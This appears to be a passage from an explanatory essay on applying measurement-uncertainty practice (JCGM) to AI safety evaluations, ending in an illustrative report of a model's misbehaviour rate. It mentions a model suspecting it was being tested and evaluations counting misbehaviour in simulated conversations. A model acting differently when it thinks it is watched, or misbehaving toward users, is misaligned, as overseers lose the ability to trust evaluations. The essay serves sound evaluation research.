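National AI institutes have begun to test models together. In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Such exercises could check uncertainty budgets only if each team built its own pipeline for an agreed target quantity and wrote down its budget before seeing the others' results. Separate tests of the same model are less useful for this because the teams may count different things, as UK AISI and Anthropic did when they measured Claude Mythos 5.2's suspicion that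 it was being tested.

### A reporting statement

JCGM recommends giving too much information rather than too little, so that others can update the result when they learn more. A report should define the target quantity, give the combined uncertainty and the coverage factor, and list every uncertainty component with its source.

A more accurate measurement needs a more detailed definition of what is being measured. The length of a one-metre steel bar has to be defined at a specific temperature and pressure if it is given to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre, but not if it is given to the nearest millimetre. In Anthropic's Siren tests, changing the instructions moved the rate for most models by more than the 14 points here, so the definition has to specify the instructions.

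JCGM also reserves the term "confidence interval" for results based entirely on Type A evaluations. The range below depends partly on a judgement, so it has a "level of confidence" instead. For the illustrative example, the statement could read:

> The estimated misbehaviour rate is 20%, with an expanded uncertainty of 14 percentage points (combined standard uncertainty 7.1 points, coverage factor 2). The range of 6% to 34% has a level of confidence of about 95% if the limits on simulator mismatch given below are right. The rate is the share of conversations with real users in which the model does anything on the attached list, and it applies only to the attached model version, instructions and safeguards. The judge marked 24% of 1,000 simulated conversations positive. The evaluators corrected this rate for the judge's errors using human-labelled conversations, in which the judge detected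 80 of 100 with misbehaviour and cleared 90 of 100 without. The standard uncertainty combines 1.9 points from the choice of questions, 3.4 from the judge's specificity, 1.1 from its sensitivity and 5.8 from simulator mismatch. The first three components come from data. The fourth is the evaluators' judgement, made without data from real use, that the real rate is within 10 points of the simulated rate, with all values equally likely. If those limits are themselves uncertain by about 50%, the expanded uncertainty is 20 points. The calculation treats the four components as independent and the human labels as correct. No other laboratory has repeated the measurement.
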